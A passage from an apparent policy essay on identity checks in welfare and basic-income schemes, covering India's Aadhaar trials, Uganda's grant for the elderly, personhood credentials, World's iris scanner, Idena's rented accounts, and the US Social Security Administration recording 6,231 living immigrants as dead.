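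A footnote in the paper shows why a finance ministry might dislike the fallback of manual payments. If genuine workers enrol and most of those who never enrol are fictitious, much of the theft continues through these payments. The government would save the most by stopping them, but any real person who had failed to get a card would then go unpaid.

### The food ration trial in Jharkhand

The second experiment took place in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states, where dealers sell subsidised grain to poor households through the Public Distribution System. The state began requiring a household member to authenticate with Aadhaar at each purchase. The dealer's device sent the person's fingerprint over the internet to the central database to be checked.

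Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, again randomised the order of the rollout, across 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The ID requirement alone didn't reduce leakage. It slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting its food, and beneficiaries who had not registered an ID beforehand received 10% less than before. The later review reports that people had to make several trips to collect a ration.

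The state then used the new sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and reduced new deliveries by that amount. A dealer who had already sold the missing grain on the side could make up for the shortage by giving his customers less. Leakage fell a lot after this change, but households also received much less food.

The second half of this result is more open to dispute, because the state changed its allocations without a random comparison group. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder on the website Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected that public summaries of the study implied there was experimental evidence of lower leakage when there was none. They seem right on that point, because the experiment itself found no reduction in leakage and the later fall is a before-and-after comparison. The evidence for the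 later fall in benefits has the same weakness, though the 10% loss comes from the experiment.

Several differences between the two programmes probably explain the results. Fingerprint checks can stop identity fraud, which made up a lot of the theft in Andhra Pradesh, but a ration dealer can still scan a customer's finger and give her four kilos when she is owed five. Andhra Pradesh also replaced the people who handed out the cash, whereas Jharkhand's customers had to go back to the same dealers.

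The fallbacks differed too. Jharkhand's ration customers could in principle use a one-time password sent to a mobile phone, but few had a working number correctly linked to Aadhaar. In Andhra Pradesh, a fingerprint on paper or the word of a trusted local official could be enough.

Perhaps most importantly, the two states used the savings differently. Andhra Pradesh kept spending the same amount, so the money officials had been stealing went to workers instead. Jharkhand supplied less grain. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that governments use authentication mainly to improve recipients' experience and treat budget savings as secondary.

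The worst cases are also hard to see in averages. The review mentions press reports of starvation deaths in households that lost their rations because they couldn't link an Aadhaar number.

### Uganda's elderly

Uganda pays a small monthly grant to people aged 80 and over, who must prove their identity and age through the national ID system. *Chased Away and Left to Die*, a 2021 report by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations, found that up to a third of adults had no national ID card.

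Old people had particular trouble. Some were too frail to travel to a registration centre, and some had fingerprints that the scanners couldn't read. Others had a card with the wrong date of birth, which made them officially too young for the grant even when everyone in the village knew they were over 80.

The report relies heavily on interviews, so it can't be used to measure how much of the exclusion the ID requirement caused compared with an older system. It does show that the people a programme is meant to help can be the least able to pass its check. Recipients of a grant for the over-80s, for example, are more likely than younger people to have worn fingerprints, poor mobility and no birth certificate.

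### How a voluntary ID becomes necessary

People could protect themselves from a bad identity system by refusing to join it, but only if they could live without the benefits that require it. India's Supreme Court set limits on compulsory Aadhaar in 2018. According to the review by Muralidharan and colleagues, the judgment allows the government to require Aadhaar for transfers between the state and citizens, such as welfare benefits and income tax, but not for children's benefits. It also stops private companies from requiring Aadhaar for services such as bank accounts. The judges recognised that compulsory use could exclude people and that programmes would need a fallback.

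The review nonetheless counted 183 central government schemes and 301 state-level uses of Aadhaar, and noted that some public and private bodies demanded it in breach of the judgment. Officials have also proposed linking Aadhaar to voter cards.

Under the judgment, someone who lives on wages can often refuse to use Aadhaar. She must use it for her taxes, but she can open a bank account without it and may never claim a benefit. If wages disappeared, the exception for welfare would cover nearly everyone's whole income.

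Pressure to verify can build over time, as it has for cooking gas customers in India. The petroleum ministry has encouraged them to verify their identity biometrically since 2023. By December 2025, 71% of customers in the government's scheme for poor households and 62% of others had done so, the Lokmat Times reported. In August 2026 the gas companies set a deadline, and Business Today's *LPG users, here's why you shouldn't miss the August 16 e-KYC deadline* (2026) quoted a notice under which customers who missed it couldn't buy cylinders at the domestic rate until they had verified. The companies then allowed another week, partly to ease long queues at distributors, according to The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today* (2026).

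A national rule followed on 1 October. According to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026), customers who decline authentication can still buy gas, but only at the market price and in smaller cylinders, if a local distributor has them. The subsidy was worth about 210 rupees on a standard cylinder in September. By then almost 90% of customers had verified their identity, but roughly 30 million had not.

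*Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) raises the question of how voluntary the ID still is. That depends on the customer's income. Refusing would cost a household that buys one gas cylinder a month about 2,500 rupees a year, which a well-paid engineer would hardly notice but a farm labourer might be unable to afford.

The burden of complying also falls more heavily on poor households. In March the ministry said that most customers needed to verify only once, but that those in the scheme for poor households had to do so every financial year to receive their targeted subsidy, according to News On AIR's *Govt Clarifies LPG Biometric Aadhaar Authentication Required Only for Unauthenticated Customers* (2026). A labourer whose fingerprints wear down can therefore pass one year and fail the next. The government has also cut the subsidised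 refills for these households from nine a year to four, whether or not their fingerprints can be read.

Liang (2026) reports in *Malaysia and MyDigital ID* that Malaysia's nominally optional digital ID is becoming essential to more and more services, while technical problems are testing public trust. If enough agencies each decide to accept only one login, a person who refuses it loses access to all of them, even if no law makes the ID compulsory.

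### Who bears the errors

Most of the exclusion in these studies resulted from errors or, predictably, from badly designed rules. None of the studies documents an official using fingerprint failures to punish critics, although the researchers weren't looking for that. On political control, the studies mainly show that a government can cut off large numbers of entitled people without intending to.

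Whoever sets the matching threshold decides who bears the errors. A loose threshold loses public money to impostors, while a strict one denies income to people whose fingerprints are worn. Officials are likely to notice fraud more than wrongful refusals, because fraud adds to their spending and refusals reduce it. In the payment records, an entitled widow who gives up after three failed scans looks the same as a fictitious recipient whom the system has removed.

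Finding out whether a refused payment stopped an improper claim or excluded an eligible person requires someone to visit households and ask. Without such data, a government can report every refusal as a saving. Muralidharan and colleagues note that independent data of this kind has become harder to get in India, where the government withheld the results of its 2017–18 national household survey.

A fallback for people who fail biometric checks means that the treasury bears more of the errors and claimants bear fewer, but it also gives power to whoever operates it. If a village official can vouch for people whose fingerprints fail, he can vouch for his friends and avoid everyone else. A one-time password avoids that problem but excludes people without phones. *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) reports that even in Britain, where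 most people have a phone and a passport, a government review of digital ID providers found gaps in the alternatives to biometrics.

An official could make the same choices deliberately to hurt a group. A minister could send old scanners to an opposition district, or end manual payments in a region where few people have cards, and the refusals would look like technical faults. These methods are imprecise, because they would also hurt the minister's supporters there. To target one protester, an official would have to change or block that person's record.

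Biometrics can also free people from petty control. The supervisor in Andhra Pradesh who held his workers' passbooks had power over them, and smartcards took much of it away. Each worker's fingerprint was checked against a record on the card she carried. In Jharkhand the check relied on a central database, so whoever controlled the database could in principle refuse anyone in the country.

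## Proving that an account belongs to one human being

The simplest way to cheat a universal basic income is to claim it more than once. Anyone who can pose as 50 people collects 50 payments. A government with a good register can catch many duplicates. A global fund, or a country where millions of people have no identity papers, would need another way to count people.

AI has made it much easier to pose as a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes software that can solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, fake a selfie of someone holding a driver's licence, and imitate another person's appearance in a video call. The paper also points out that false benefit claims use up an agency's resources even when its staff catch them.

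### How duplicate claims dilute a fund

Suppose a fund divides $1 billion a month equally among a million people, so that each gets $1,000. One of them then sets up 1,000 fake accounts. The fund now has 1,001,000 accounts to pay, and each receives

$1,000,000,000 / 1,001,000 ≈ $999

Each honest recipient loses a dollar, which few would notice, while the cheat collects $1 million a month. If a thousand people, just 0.1% of the population, did the same, they would add a million accounts and cut the payment per account to $500.

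In general, if the fund holds F and has N real people and D duplicates on its books, each account gets F/(N + D). A fake account is profitable as long as that payment exceeds c, the monthly cost of keeping the account going. If nobody catches them, cheats will keep adding accounts until

F / (N + D) = c

The payment therefore falls until it equals the cost of a fake account. If AI lowered that cost to $50, the fund would pay 20 million accounts, 19 million of them fake, and the welder from the earlier examples would get $50.

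A government could promise each claimant a fixed $1,000 instead. Honest people would still get their full payment, but every fake account would increase government spending, and cheating would always be profitable. Either way, the payer has to make fake accounts expensive to create.

### Documents, bodies, neighbours and gatherings

Most payers start with government documents. Many passports contain a chip that a phone can read, and one tool, ZKPassport, handles passports from more than 120 countries, according to IPTF, a privacy group connected with the Ethereum blockchain. But Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Someone with two citizenships can also enrol twice, and a government can refuse to issue a document or cancel it later.

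Biometric enrolment can include stateless people who have no papers, but matching errors can shut out honest people. The organisation that runs the scanners and the database decides what happens to those wrongly rejected, and it can also decide which towns get a scanner.

In a vouching system, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person they know. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) reviews such schemes and argues that identity systems built only on claims signed by trusted third parties create no new source of legitimacy. Vouching gives friends and neighbours the power to refuse someone. A recent migrant, or a widow who has fallen out with her village, might find nobody willing to vouch for her. Groups of friends can also vouch for people who don't exist, which IPTF warns is easy to do at scale.

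In-person events rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. At a "pseudonym party", everyone in a region gathers at the same hour and each person leaves with one token. The organisers don't need to know anyone's name, and nobody has to revoke tokens because they expire at the next event. Anyone who misses that event loses their status, which is hard on people who are in hospital, in prison or caring for a baby. Police could also keep a district from enrolling by closing the road.

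### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is one real human being, ideally without showing which one. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the services the holder uses pool their records. They leave the method of enrolment open, so a state might give one credential to every holder of a tax number.

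Buterin (2025), in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?*, sets out the usual cryptography. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, and "ZK" stands for zero-knowledge. In the welder's case, it would work as follows:

1. The issuer checks that she is a real person and hasn't enrolled before.
2. Her phone stores a long secret number, s. It puts s through a hash function, H, which produces a code that nobody can feasibly turn back into s. The issuer adds the code, H(s), to a public list.
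3. To claim her income, her phone calculates a second code, H(s, fund), and sends it to the fund with a proof that the same secret produced one of the codes on the public list.
4. If she tries to claim twice, her phone produces the same code again, and the fund rejects it.

If a woman who claims from the fund joins a library, her phone calculates H(s, library), and without s nobody can tell that the claimant and the library member are the same person.

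Step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a fact without revealing the data behind it. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you tell her whether she swapped. If you couldn't see a difference, you would have to guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red. In the same way, the welder's phone proves to the fund that the welder is on the list without showing where.

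### What the issuer can still do

This design helps protect individuals from being cut off, because a ministry that wanted to punish the welder for joining a protest couldn't tell which of a million codes was hers. But much of that protection is lost if the fund pays into an ordinary bank account, because the bank knows who owns it.

It does much less to limit the issuer, which can refuse to enrol her. Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire, or holders to authenticate again at intervals, so that thieves and buyers can't use other people's credentials indefinitely. Each renewal gives the issuer another chance to refuse her. To revoke one person's credential before it expires, the issuer needs some record connecting her to it. Without that record, it can't single her out even under a government order, but it will probably want short expiry dates to deal with theft.

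Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile government could deny dissidents credentials, for instance by controlling access to the scanning hardware. Better mathematics doesn't obviously help. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues set out to give the field a rigorous foundation in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026), but their framework still relies on credentials from "trusted authorities".

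Adler and colleagues' main answer is to have several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. If the tax office turned the welder away, she could try a charity. This works well for social media, where having three accounts does little harm, but less well for money. Suppose the billion-dollar fund accepts credentials from five issuers, and half the population holds one credential while the other half holds all five. The fund then receives three million claims and pays $333 on each, so people with one credential get $333 a month and people with five get $1,667.

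The issuers could prevent this by comparing their lists, but then an error or a political order affecting one list could spread to the others. A payer that wants to count everyone exactly once therefore has trouble giving people a genuine second chance.

### Buterin's objections to one identity per person

Buterin thinks zero-knowledge proofs solve important problems but the rule of one identity per person creates others. Today someone can easily keep about five Google accounts and use one to say things she wouldn't say under her own name. If services demanded a one-per-person credential, most would probably allow her only one account, and she could lose the option of speaking under another name even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

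Buterin also worries that a government or an employer could force someone to hand over her secret, which would reveal every account she has made with it. He points out that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. A benefits office could likewise refuse to pay people who don't hand over the secret.

Adler and colleagues partly answer the worry about pseudonyms by noting that a website could allow each credential holder, say, three verified accounts that nobody can link. But Buterin argues in his post that if everyone knows each person has five identities, a bully can demand all five. Engineers could also design the system so that nobody can prove which account is hers without the service's help. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but wouldn't rule it out.

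He would prefer to let people buy extra identities at a steeply rising price, with the total cost of N identities roughly proportional to N². For a basic income, he would make the first one free. Suppose the second costs $300 a month and each further one costs $200 more than the one before. The sixth then costs $1,100, so nobody would buy it to collect another $1,000. The cheat with 1,000 fake accounts would pay about $100 million a month. The rule would therefore be good at stopping large-scale fraud, but payments would still be unequal, because anyone with some spare money could profit from holding five identities, while people who couldn't afford a second would lose out.

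Buterin recommends pluralistic identity, in which people have friends vouch for them or use one of many competing forms of ID. Someone whom one system wrongly rejects can then use another. He thinks this stops working if any single ID gets close to 100% of the market, because services can then demand it from everyone. McMullen agrees in *ZK Won't Save Us*, but has a commercial interest in the market staying open as co-founder of Billions Network, an identity company. IPTF objects that strong proofs such as passports need a cooperative government, while weak ones such as email addresses are easy to fake in bulk.

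### World and its iris scanner

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the best-known private attempt to give every human being one digital identity. Sam Altman of OpenAI founded its developer, Tools for Humanity, with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern in 2019 and was its chairman as of 2025.

A new user looks into the Orb, a spherical device that photographs her face and eyes and checks that she is a live person. Software turns the images of her irises into a template, the iris code, and checks it for duplicates. If it finds none, she gets a World ID, which she uses through zero-knowledge proofs. The cryptography blog post *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* calls the iris one of the most "entropy-rich" features people have, meaning it varies enormously from person to person. It also reports fears that the company might misuse such a large collection of biometric data.

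According to World, the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes its own copy. In May 2024 the company moved its iris codes to secure multi-party computation. Several computers each hold a fragment of a code that is meaningless alone, and together they can check for a match without reassembling the code. World says it has deleted the old codes. Splitting the codes protects people from a thief who breaks into one computer, but it doesn't stop the company from refusing someone.

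The Orb could also fail to keep out fake people. World itself expects that determined attackers may fool or compromise an Orb, according to its white paper, as quoted in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

World says that discussions of UBI inspired the way it distributes its cryptocurrency, WLD. New users in some countries receive tokens when they enrol and, according to Buterin, a small but regular supply afterwards. The tokens are worth only what buyers will pay for them, and the project reserved about 21% of all tokens for its investors and for employees of the organisations that built it. Buterin doesn't expect tokens like these to come close to covering subsistence, and he thinks government programmes would matter much more even in an economy a thousand times richer.

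World is also far from universal. Almost 18 million people had verified themselves with an Orb by April 2026, less than 2% of the project's original goal of a billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider's coverage. The total was about 15 million in September 2025. At that pace, World would need almost two centuries to reach its goal.

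Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June, after several senior managers had left. The World Foundation then raised $52.5 million, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). World has been moving towards selling identity checks to other businesses. The dating app Tinder gives Orb-verified users a badge. World also launched tools for banks in October, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). If banks made its ID compulsory, World could affect people's incomes without paying them a basic income.

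### Regulators' orders and the company's answers

Several governments have stopped World from scanning people, at least for a while:

| Date | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Kenya | Suspended enrolment; in May 2025 Kenya also ordered World to delete all biometric data from the country |
| March 2024 | Spain's data protection agency | Ordered a three-month halt to biometric collection and told World to block the data it already had |
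| March 2024 | Portugal's data protection authority | Ordered a temporary halt, partly because World had collected minors' data and users couldn't withdraw consent |
| May 2024 | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Found that World had broken the privacy law |
| May 2025 | Indonesia's communications ministry | Suspended operations after complaints from the public |
| October 2025 | The Philippines' privacy commission | Ordered World to stop collecting and processing personal data |
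| November 2025 | Thailand's data protection committee | Ordered World to stop scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people |

World asked a Madrid court to block the Spanish order and lost. Kenyan police dropped their criminal investigation in June 2024, and World was able to resume work there before the order to delete its data. World called the Philippine order a "setback for responsible digital innovation" and said it had spent a year on compliance, processed biometric data locally and deleted it within seconds. Altman has been more conciliatory. According to IAPP (2025), the association of privacy professionals, he told a privacy conference that regulators' reactions were understandable for such a new technology.

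The Philippine commission's reasoning matters most for a society without wages. The commission held that people's consent was invalid because World had offered them money for their scans. If a few tokens can undermine consent, a payment that covers someone's food and rent surely can. On that reasoning, a basic income could not rely on consent to an iris scan unless people could get the same money another way.

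Regulators can also hurt the people they are trying to protect. If a basic income were paid through World IDs, an order to stop scanning would exclude everyone who hadn't yet enrolled. Deleting the iris codes would destroy the evidence that 1.2 million Thais had already signed up, so some of them could enrol again and claim twice.

Other identity companies face the same risk. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*, reports that Yoti withdrew its app after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users kept the app but stopped getting updates, and an appeal could bring it back. People who relied on such an app for their income would need another way to prove their identity while the courts decided.

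### Renting a real person's account

Even a perfect scanner would not detect cheating in which a real person enrols once and then lets somebody else control her account, because the account would pass every check for fake people and duplicates.

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, paid each verified person a small basic income. Every one to three weeks, participants logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that bots couldn't solve at the time, so hardly anyone could pass the test for more than one account.

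Idena also tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. Withdrawing that money destroyed the account's verified status. This made buying an account risky, because the seller could take the buyer's cash and then withdraw the locked money, leaving the account worthless.

Cheats turned to renting other people's accounts. Operators, whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers", paid people to keep turning up for the puzzles, but took their secret keys and controlled their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts. The rewards that attracted the operators were worth only $2 to $14 per account in each round.

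Nikulin founded Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman held its tokens, so they had a financial reason to play the problem down. That makes the finding more convincing. But Idena was small and paid in cryptocurrency, so its figures don't show how common renting would be in a national programme with courts and police.

An income of $1,000 a month would be a much bigger prize. A lender might offer the welder $300 today in return for control of her account, and if she had nothing else to live on, she might accept. The lender would then have power over her income that no law had granted. Adler and colleagues expect that where a service lets one credential open many accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, in which people pass the check and hand over their accounts. They recommend limiting how often each credential can be used with a service. That makes a rented credential less useful to a spammer,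 but it doesn't deter someone who only wants one person's basic income.

Rescanning a recipient's eyes every month would stop her from selling her account outright, because the buyer couldn't pass the scan. She could still rent it out by passing the scan herself and letting a lender take the money. Monthly scans would also give the issuer twelve chances a year to turn her away.

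## Changing a person's status in an official register

An official who edits a benefit recipient's entry in the register can do much more damage than a faulty fingerprint check, which costs the recipient one payment. Employers, banks and benefit offices often rely on the same register, so a single edit can end her benefits, stop her wages and freeze her savings without anyone at those institutions making a decision about her.

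### How one entry spreads

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays federal pensions and issues the Social Security numbers that people need for legal work, many benefits and most dealings with banks. Its master record of these numbers, the Numident, has a field for each person's date of death. When someone fills in that field, software copies the entry to the Death Master File, which government agencies, banks, credit bureaus and employers use.

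When a living person is recorded as dead, banks freeze their accounts and cards, agencies stop their benefits, and they can't legally work, according to a whistleblower disclosure by Jeremiah Schofield, an SSA executive until October 2025. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) attached the disclosure to a letter. Another former official, Tiffany Flick, told a court that people in this position might also be unable to rent a car or get disaster aid, and that insurers could cancel their life insurance, The Independent reported.

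Each of these institutions has a sensible reason to trust the file. The file helps prevent more than $50 million a month in improper payments, according to a senators' letter on the website Capitol Releases. A bank that stops a dead customer's card is usually protecting the customer's estate from thieves.

If the ministry in the earlier example of the electrician and the welder could have the electrician recorded as dead, she would lose her wages along with the transfer, and the bank would freeze her $2,000 of savings. Over six months she would be $6,000 short of subsistence, like the welder. Restoring payments within two months was just fast enough for the welder when she could spend her savings. With their savings frozen, the same delay would leave both women $2,000 short. Wages therefore protect people from the payer only if employers don't rely on a register that the payer can change.

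Corrections are often slow even when nobody disputes that the entry is wrong. The SSA says that fewer than 9,900 of the more than 3 million deaths reported each year, or less than a third of 1%, are errors, according to The Baltimore Banner. The newspaper describes a lawsuit over one such error involving a woman named Evans, who faxed a "Living Status Information Form" to the federal personnel office. The SSA has called the process of fixing such an error "long and challenging", according to CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants*.

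Schofield says people must prove in person that they are alive and may wait weeks to be "resurrected", the agency's term. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reported backlogs at the centres that process these cases. Staff didn't always record why they had removed a mistaken death entry, according to the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). Without those reasons, it is harder to find out what caused an error or prevent another.

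### Recording 6,231 living immigrants as dead

In April 2025 the US government deliberately used this system against immigrants whom the previous administration had let in on parole, a temporary permission to stay, and who had lawfully obtained Social Security numbers.

On 7 April Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, sent two memos to Leland Dudek, the SSA's acting commissioner. She asked him to take "all measures consistent with law" to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using their Social Security numbers with banks, employers and state agencies.

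Dudek agreed that evening, in an email that the Social Security Administration (2025) later released. He wrote that the agency had no appropriate way to revoke a Social Security number and that the Social Security Act did not address the matter. He therefore directed staff to rename the death file the "Ineligible Master File" and add anyone whom law enforcement called ineligible for benefits. He wrote that the "financial lives" of these people "will be terminated".

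The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent its list the next morning. Its email, also released by the Social Security Administration (SSA), described the people listed as parolees who were on the terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. They had been in the country with permission until DHS ended their parole that same day. The email mentions written notice to each person that their parole had ended, but no notice that the SSA was about to record them as dead.

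The White House gave a second reason, which had little to do with security. A spokeswoman said that "removing the monetary incentive" for people to come and stay would encourage them to "self-deport".

Many SSA staff thought the order was illegal. Schofield's office refused to carry it out because the agency's rules require evidence of death. He says a policy colleague, the agency's lawyers and his supervisor agreed with him. His supervisor left abruptly within two weeks, and he believes she was forced out. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* cites a Washington Post report that the agency had removed a senior executive who objected.

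These refusals didn't stop the first list, because another office could edit the same records. While Schofield's team looked for a lawful alternative, the agency's technology office entered the deaths on the orders of Scott Coulter, its chief information officer. Coulter had come from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. According to the disclosure, his staff wanted several days to check the names, but Coulter said the White House was calling him and demanded the entries that day. They finished the next morning, after flagging about 40 records where details such as the name or date of birth didn't match the number.

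The Social Security Administration (SSA) recorded everyone on the list as having died on 8 March 2025. The list contained 6,231 people, according to a letter from the agency's internal watchdog, the SSA Office of Inspector General (2025).

Some of the disclosure's account of the technology office comes from unnamed colleagues, but the released emails and the inspector general's letter confirm Dudek's order and the false entries. The evidence for the security rationale is weaker. Schofield says DHS gave the agency no proof that the people were criminals or terrorists. The list included a 13-year-old, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the disclosure, and staff who checked some of the youngest names found no evidence of crimes. But that check might not have revealed why someone was on a watch list.

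Schofield's office learned that the deaths had been recorded when field offices called to ask how to handle people who were listed as dead but had come in person. By 18 April the agency had reinstated more than 30 people who had brought driver's licences, work permits and other papers, according to Newser's *Immigrants Deemed Dead Show Up at SSA Offices* (2025). That was about one in 200 of those on the list. It is unclear how many of the others lost a job or a bank account.

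Probably few of these immigrants lost a pension. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* notes that many workers without permanent residence pay into the system but never work long enough to qualify. The threat was mainly to their wages and bank accounts, so having a job gave them little protection.

### The second list

In late April, Schofield says, DHS sent a list of 2.7 million more people to record as dead. A colleague checked a random sample of 25. The vast majority were US citizens or permanent residents, and only two needed further investigation to see whether they were in the country illegally. Although the sample was small, it is strong evidence that fewer than half the people on the list were in the country illegally. If half had been, the chance of finding two or fewer in a random 25 would have been about 1 in 100,000.

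Schofield refused again. He says that in May he heard a phone call in which Jon Koval, a DOGE member who had moved to DHS, said the department wanted people on the list either to leave the country because their lives had become impossible or to go to a Social Security office to prove they were alive. At the office, Koval said, immigration officers could detain them or staff could send them on to be detained.

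The claim about the call depends on Schofield's sworn account. If he is right, the procedure for correcting the error was part of the threat, because a person who tried to recover her income would risk arrest. A citizen wrongly listed could have gone to the office safely, but an immigrant unsure of her status might have decided to live without the money.

The SSA says it never added the 2.7 million names, according to FedScoop's *Democrats push SSA on reported DOGE plan to ‘kill off’ living individuals*. That matches what Schofield knew when he left. Staff resistance may therefore have worked the second time, though news coverage and the agency's experience with the first list may also have helped.

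### From "dead" to "unverified"

The SSA removed the false death entries from its records in early June 2025. From 23 June it instead marked the 6,231 people with a special indicator for someone who may have obtained a Social Security number properly but has no current immigration status. By July, newspapers were reporting that these people appeared as "unverified" in the system that banks use to check Social Security numbers.

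One official told The New York Times that the new label would achieve the same goal by warning third parties that people with the label might not be eligible for services, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security ‘Resurrects’ Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked*. Ten members of Congress warned that these people could still be unable to work, open a bank account or receive federal benefits. Their citizen children could also lose survivor benefits, according to the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez's *Sánchez, colleagues to Trump administration* (2025).

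The new label is probably less harmful than a death entry. Schofield's team had proposed something similar for the second list because it wouldn't trigger the automatic freezes. A bank that sees "unverified" has to decide what to do, and some banks may keep the customer. But the label is harder to challenge. A living person can prove that she isn't dead, but someone whose parole has ended can't get the label removed by showing that the record is wrong, because the government changed her status before it changed the record. Kuwait has done this on a larger scale by withdrawing people's citizenship.

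### What the courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether the false death entries were legal. In August 2025 the inspector general said the office's auditors didn't plan to look into them further.

A separate case about the ending of parole could also matter to some of the people on the death list. In April 2025 DHS emailed termination notices to as many as 985,000 people who had entered through appointments on a government app. On 31 March 2026 a judge cancelled the terminations for those covered by the lawsuit and ordered DHS to restore their parole, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Three weeks later DHS said it would terminate their parole again, with individual notices. The judge ruled in July that it could, but penalised the department for not first undoing the harm from the original terminations. A government that loses in court can therefore restore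 a person's status and then remove it again by a different procedure.

In another lawsuit, unions and other groups tried to keep DOGE out of the SSA's data. The Supreme Court suspended an injunction that had limited DOGE's access, and in April 2026 an appeals court threw out the injunction because the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). Democracy Forward's *Stopping DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Americans’ Social Security Data* reports that four days later the trial court allowed the plaintiffs to investigate how DOGE had used the data.

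A June 2026 ruling went further towards limiting how widely one entry can spread. It concerned SAVE, a DHS tool that Congress created to help agencies keep government benefits from going to noncitizens. The administration had expanded SAVE with SSA data, and at least 25 states had used it to check their voter rolls. The judge ruled the expanded version unlawful because Congress had expressly forbidden the government to centralise Americans' personal information, according to *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (Swenson and Hussein, 2026).

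The case also showed how an accidental error can spread between registers. According to the League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, the SSA doesn't consistently update an immigrant's record when she becomes a citizen. The outdated entry does little damage while it stays in one agency's files, but she can lose her vote once election officials start relying on it.

### India's voter cards

In India, a minister proposed making welfare payments depend on the voter roll just after the Special Intensive Revision, a recheck of who may vote, had removed millions of names from it. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) reports that the revision had struck off about 130 million people by mid-November 2026, many of them Muslims, women or poor. Some had presumably died, moved or registered twice, so the total doesn't show how many eligible voters were removed.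 If even 5% of the removals were mistakes, 6.5 million people would have been wrongly struck off.

On 30 October the minister for village councils, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for identifying benefit recipients. They would need to give their voter card number and pass a biometric check (Choubey, 2026, *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*). Singh argued that Aadhaar was too easy to get because every locality now had an enrolment centre that could make a card for anyone within five minutes.

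Singh's criticism of the Aadhaar register's quality had some basis. In 2015 Delhi had 128 Aadhaar numbers for every 100 adults, although the agency that runs Aadhaar blamed old census figures and migration. The agency has also been slow to cancel dead people's numbers. But a voter card is a poor replacement. Only adult citizens can get one, and each voter belongs to a single constituency, which is awkward for people who move to find work. Aadhaar is also the obvious database for checking recipients' fingerprints, so they might have needed it anyway.

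Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, called the plan a "conspiracy" and asked whether food rations and pensions would be next. He said it was a way to steal elections and stay in power permanently, according to IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026). There is no public evidence that Singh intended this. But under the plan, a person removed from the voter roll would have lost both her payment and her vote, and the vote is one of recipients' main protections against cuts.

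On 6 November Singh said Gandhi had misunderstood, and that Aadhaar would remain, with biometric checks and the voter card number added to it. He said the aim was to pay genuine recipients in full and keep middlemen from taking a share. This may have calmed people who feared that Aadhaar would become useless, but it didn't help anyone missing from the voter roll. A recipient who must show two documents can't qualify if she lacks either, so adding the voter card could exclude people without letting anyone new in.

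E. A. S. Sarma, a former senior finance ministry official, told Governance Now that the minister's original proposal would violate the Aadhaar Act, which Parliament passed in 2016 to direct benefits to the right people. On 12 November a civil society group asked the government to promise that nobody would lose benefits for not being on the voter roll, according to The New Indian Express' *Civil society group urges Centre to delink welfare benefits from voter roll* (2026).

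By 16 November there were no reports of a formal order, and it was still unclear which benefits Singh had meant. Some people thought he meant only a new village development scheme. So far, the voter card requirement is a proposal, and there is no evidence that it has stopped anyone's payment.

The revision could still affect payments later if a government issued such an order. A woman who had not contested her removal because she rarely voted would then lose her pension because of it. She could ask the pension office for a hearing, but that office would only have copied a decision election officials had made months earlier.

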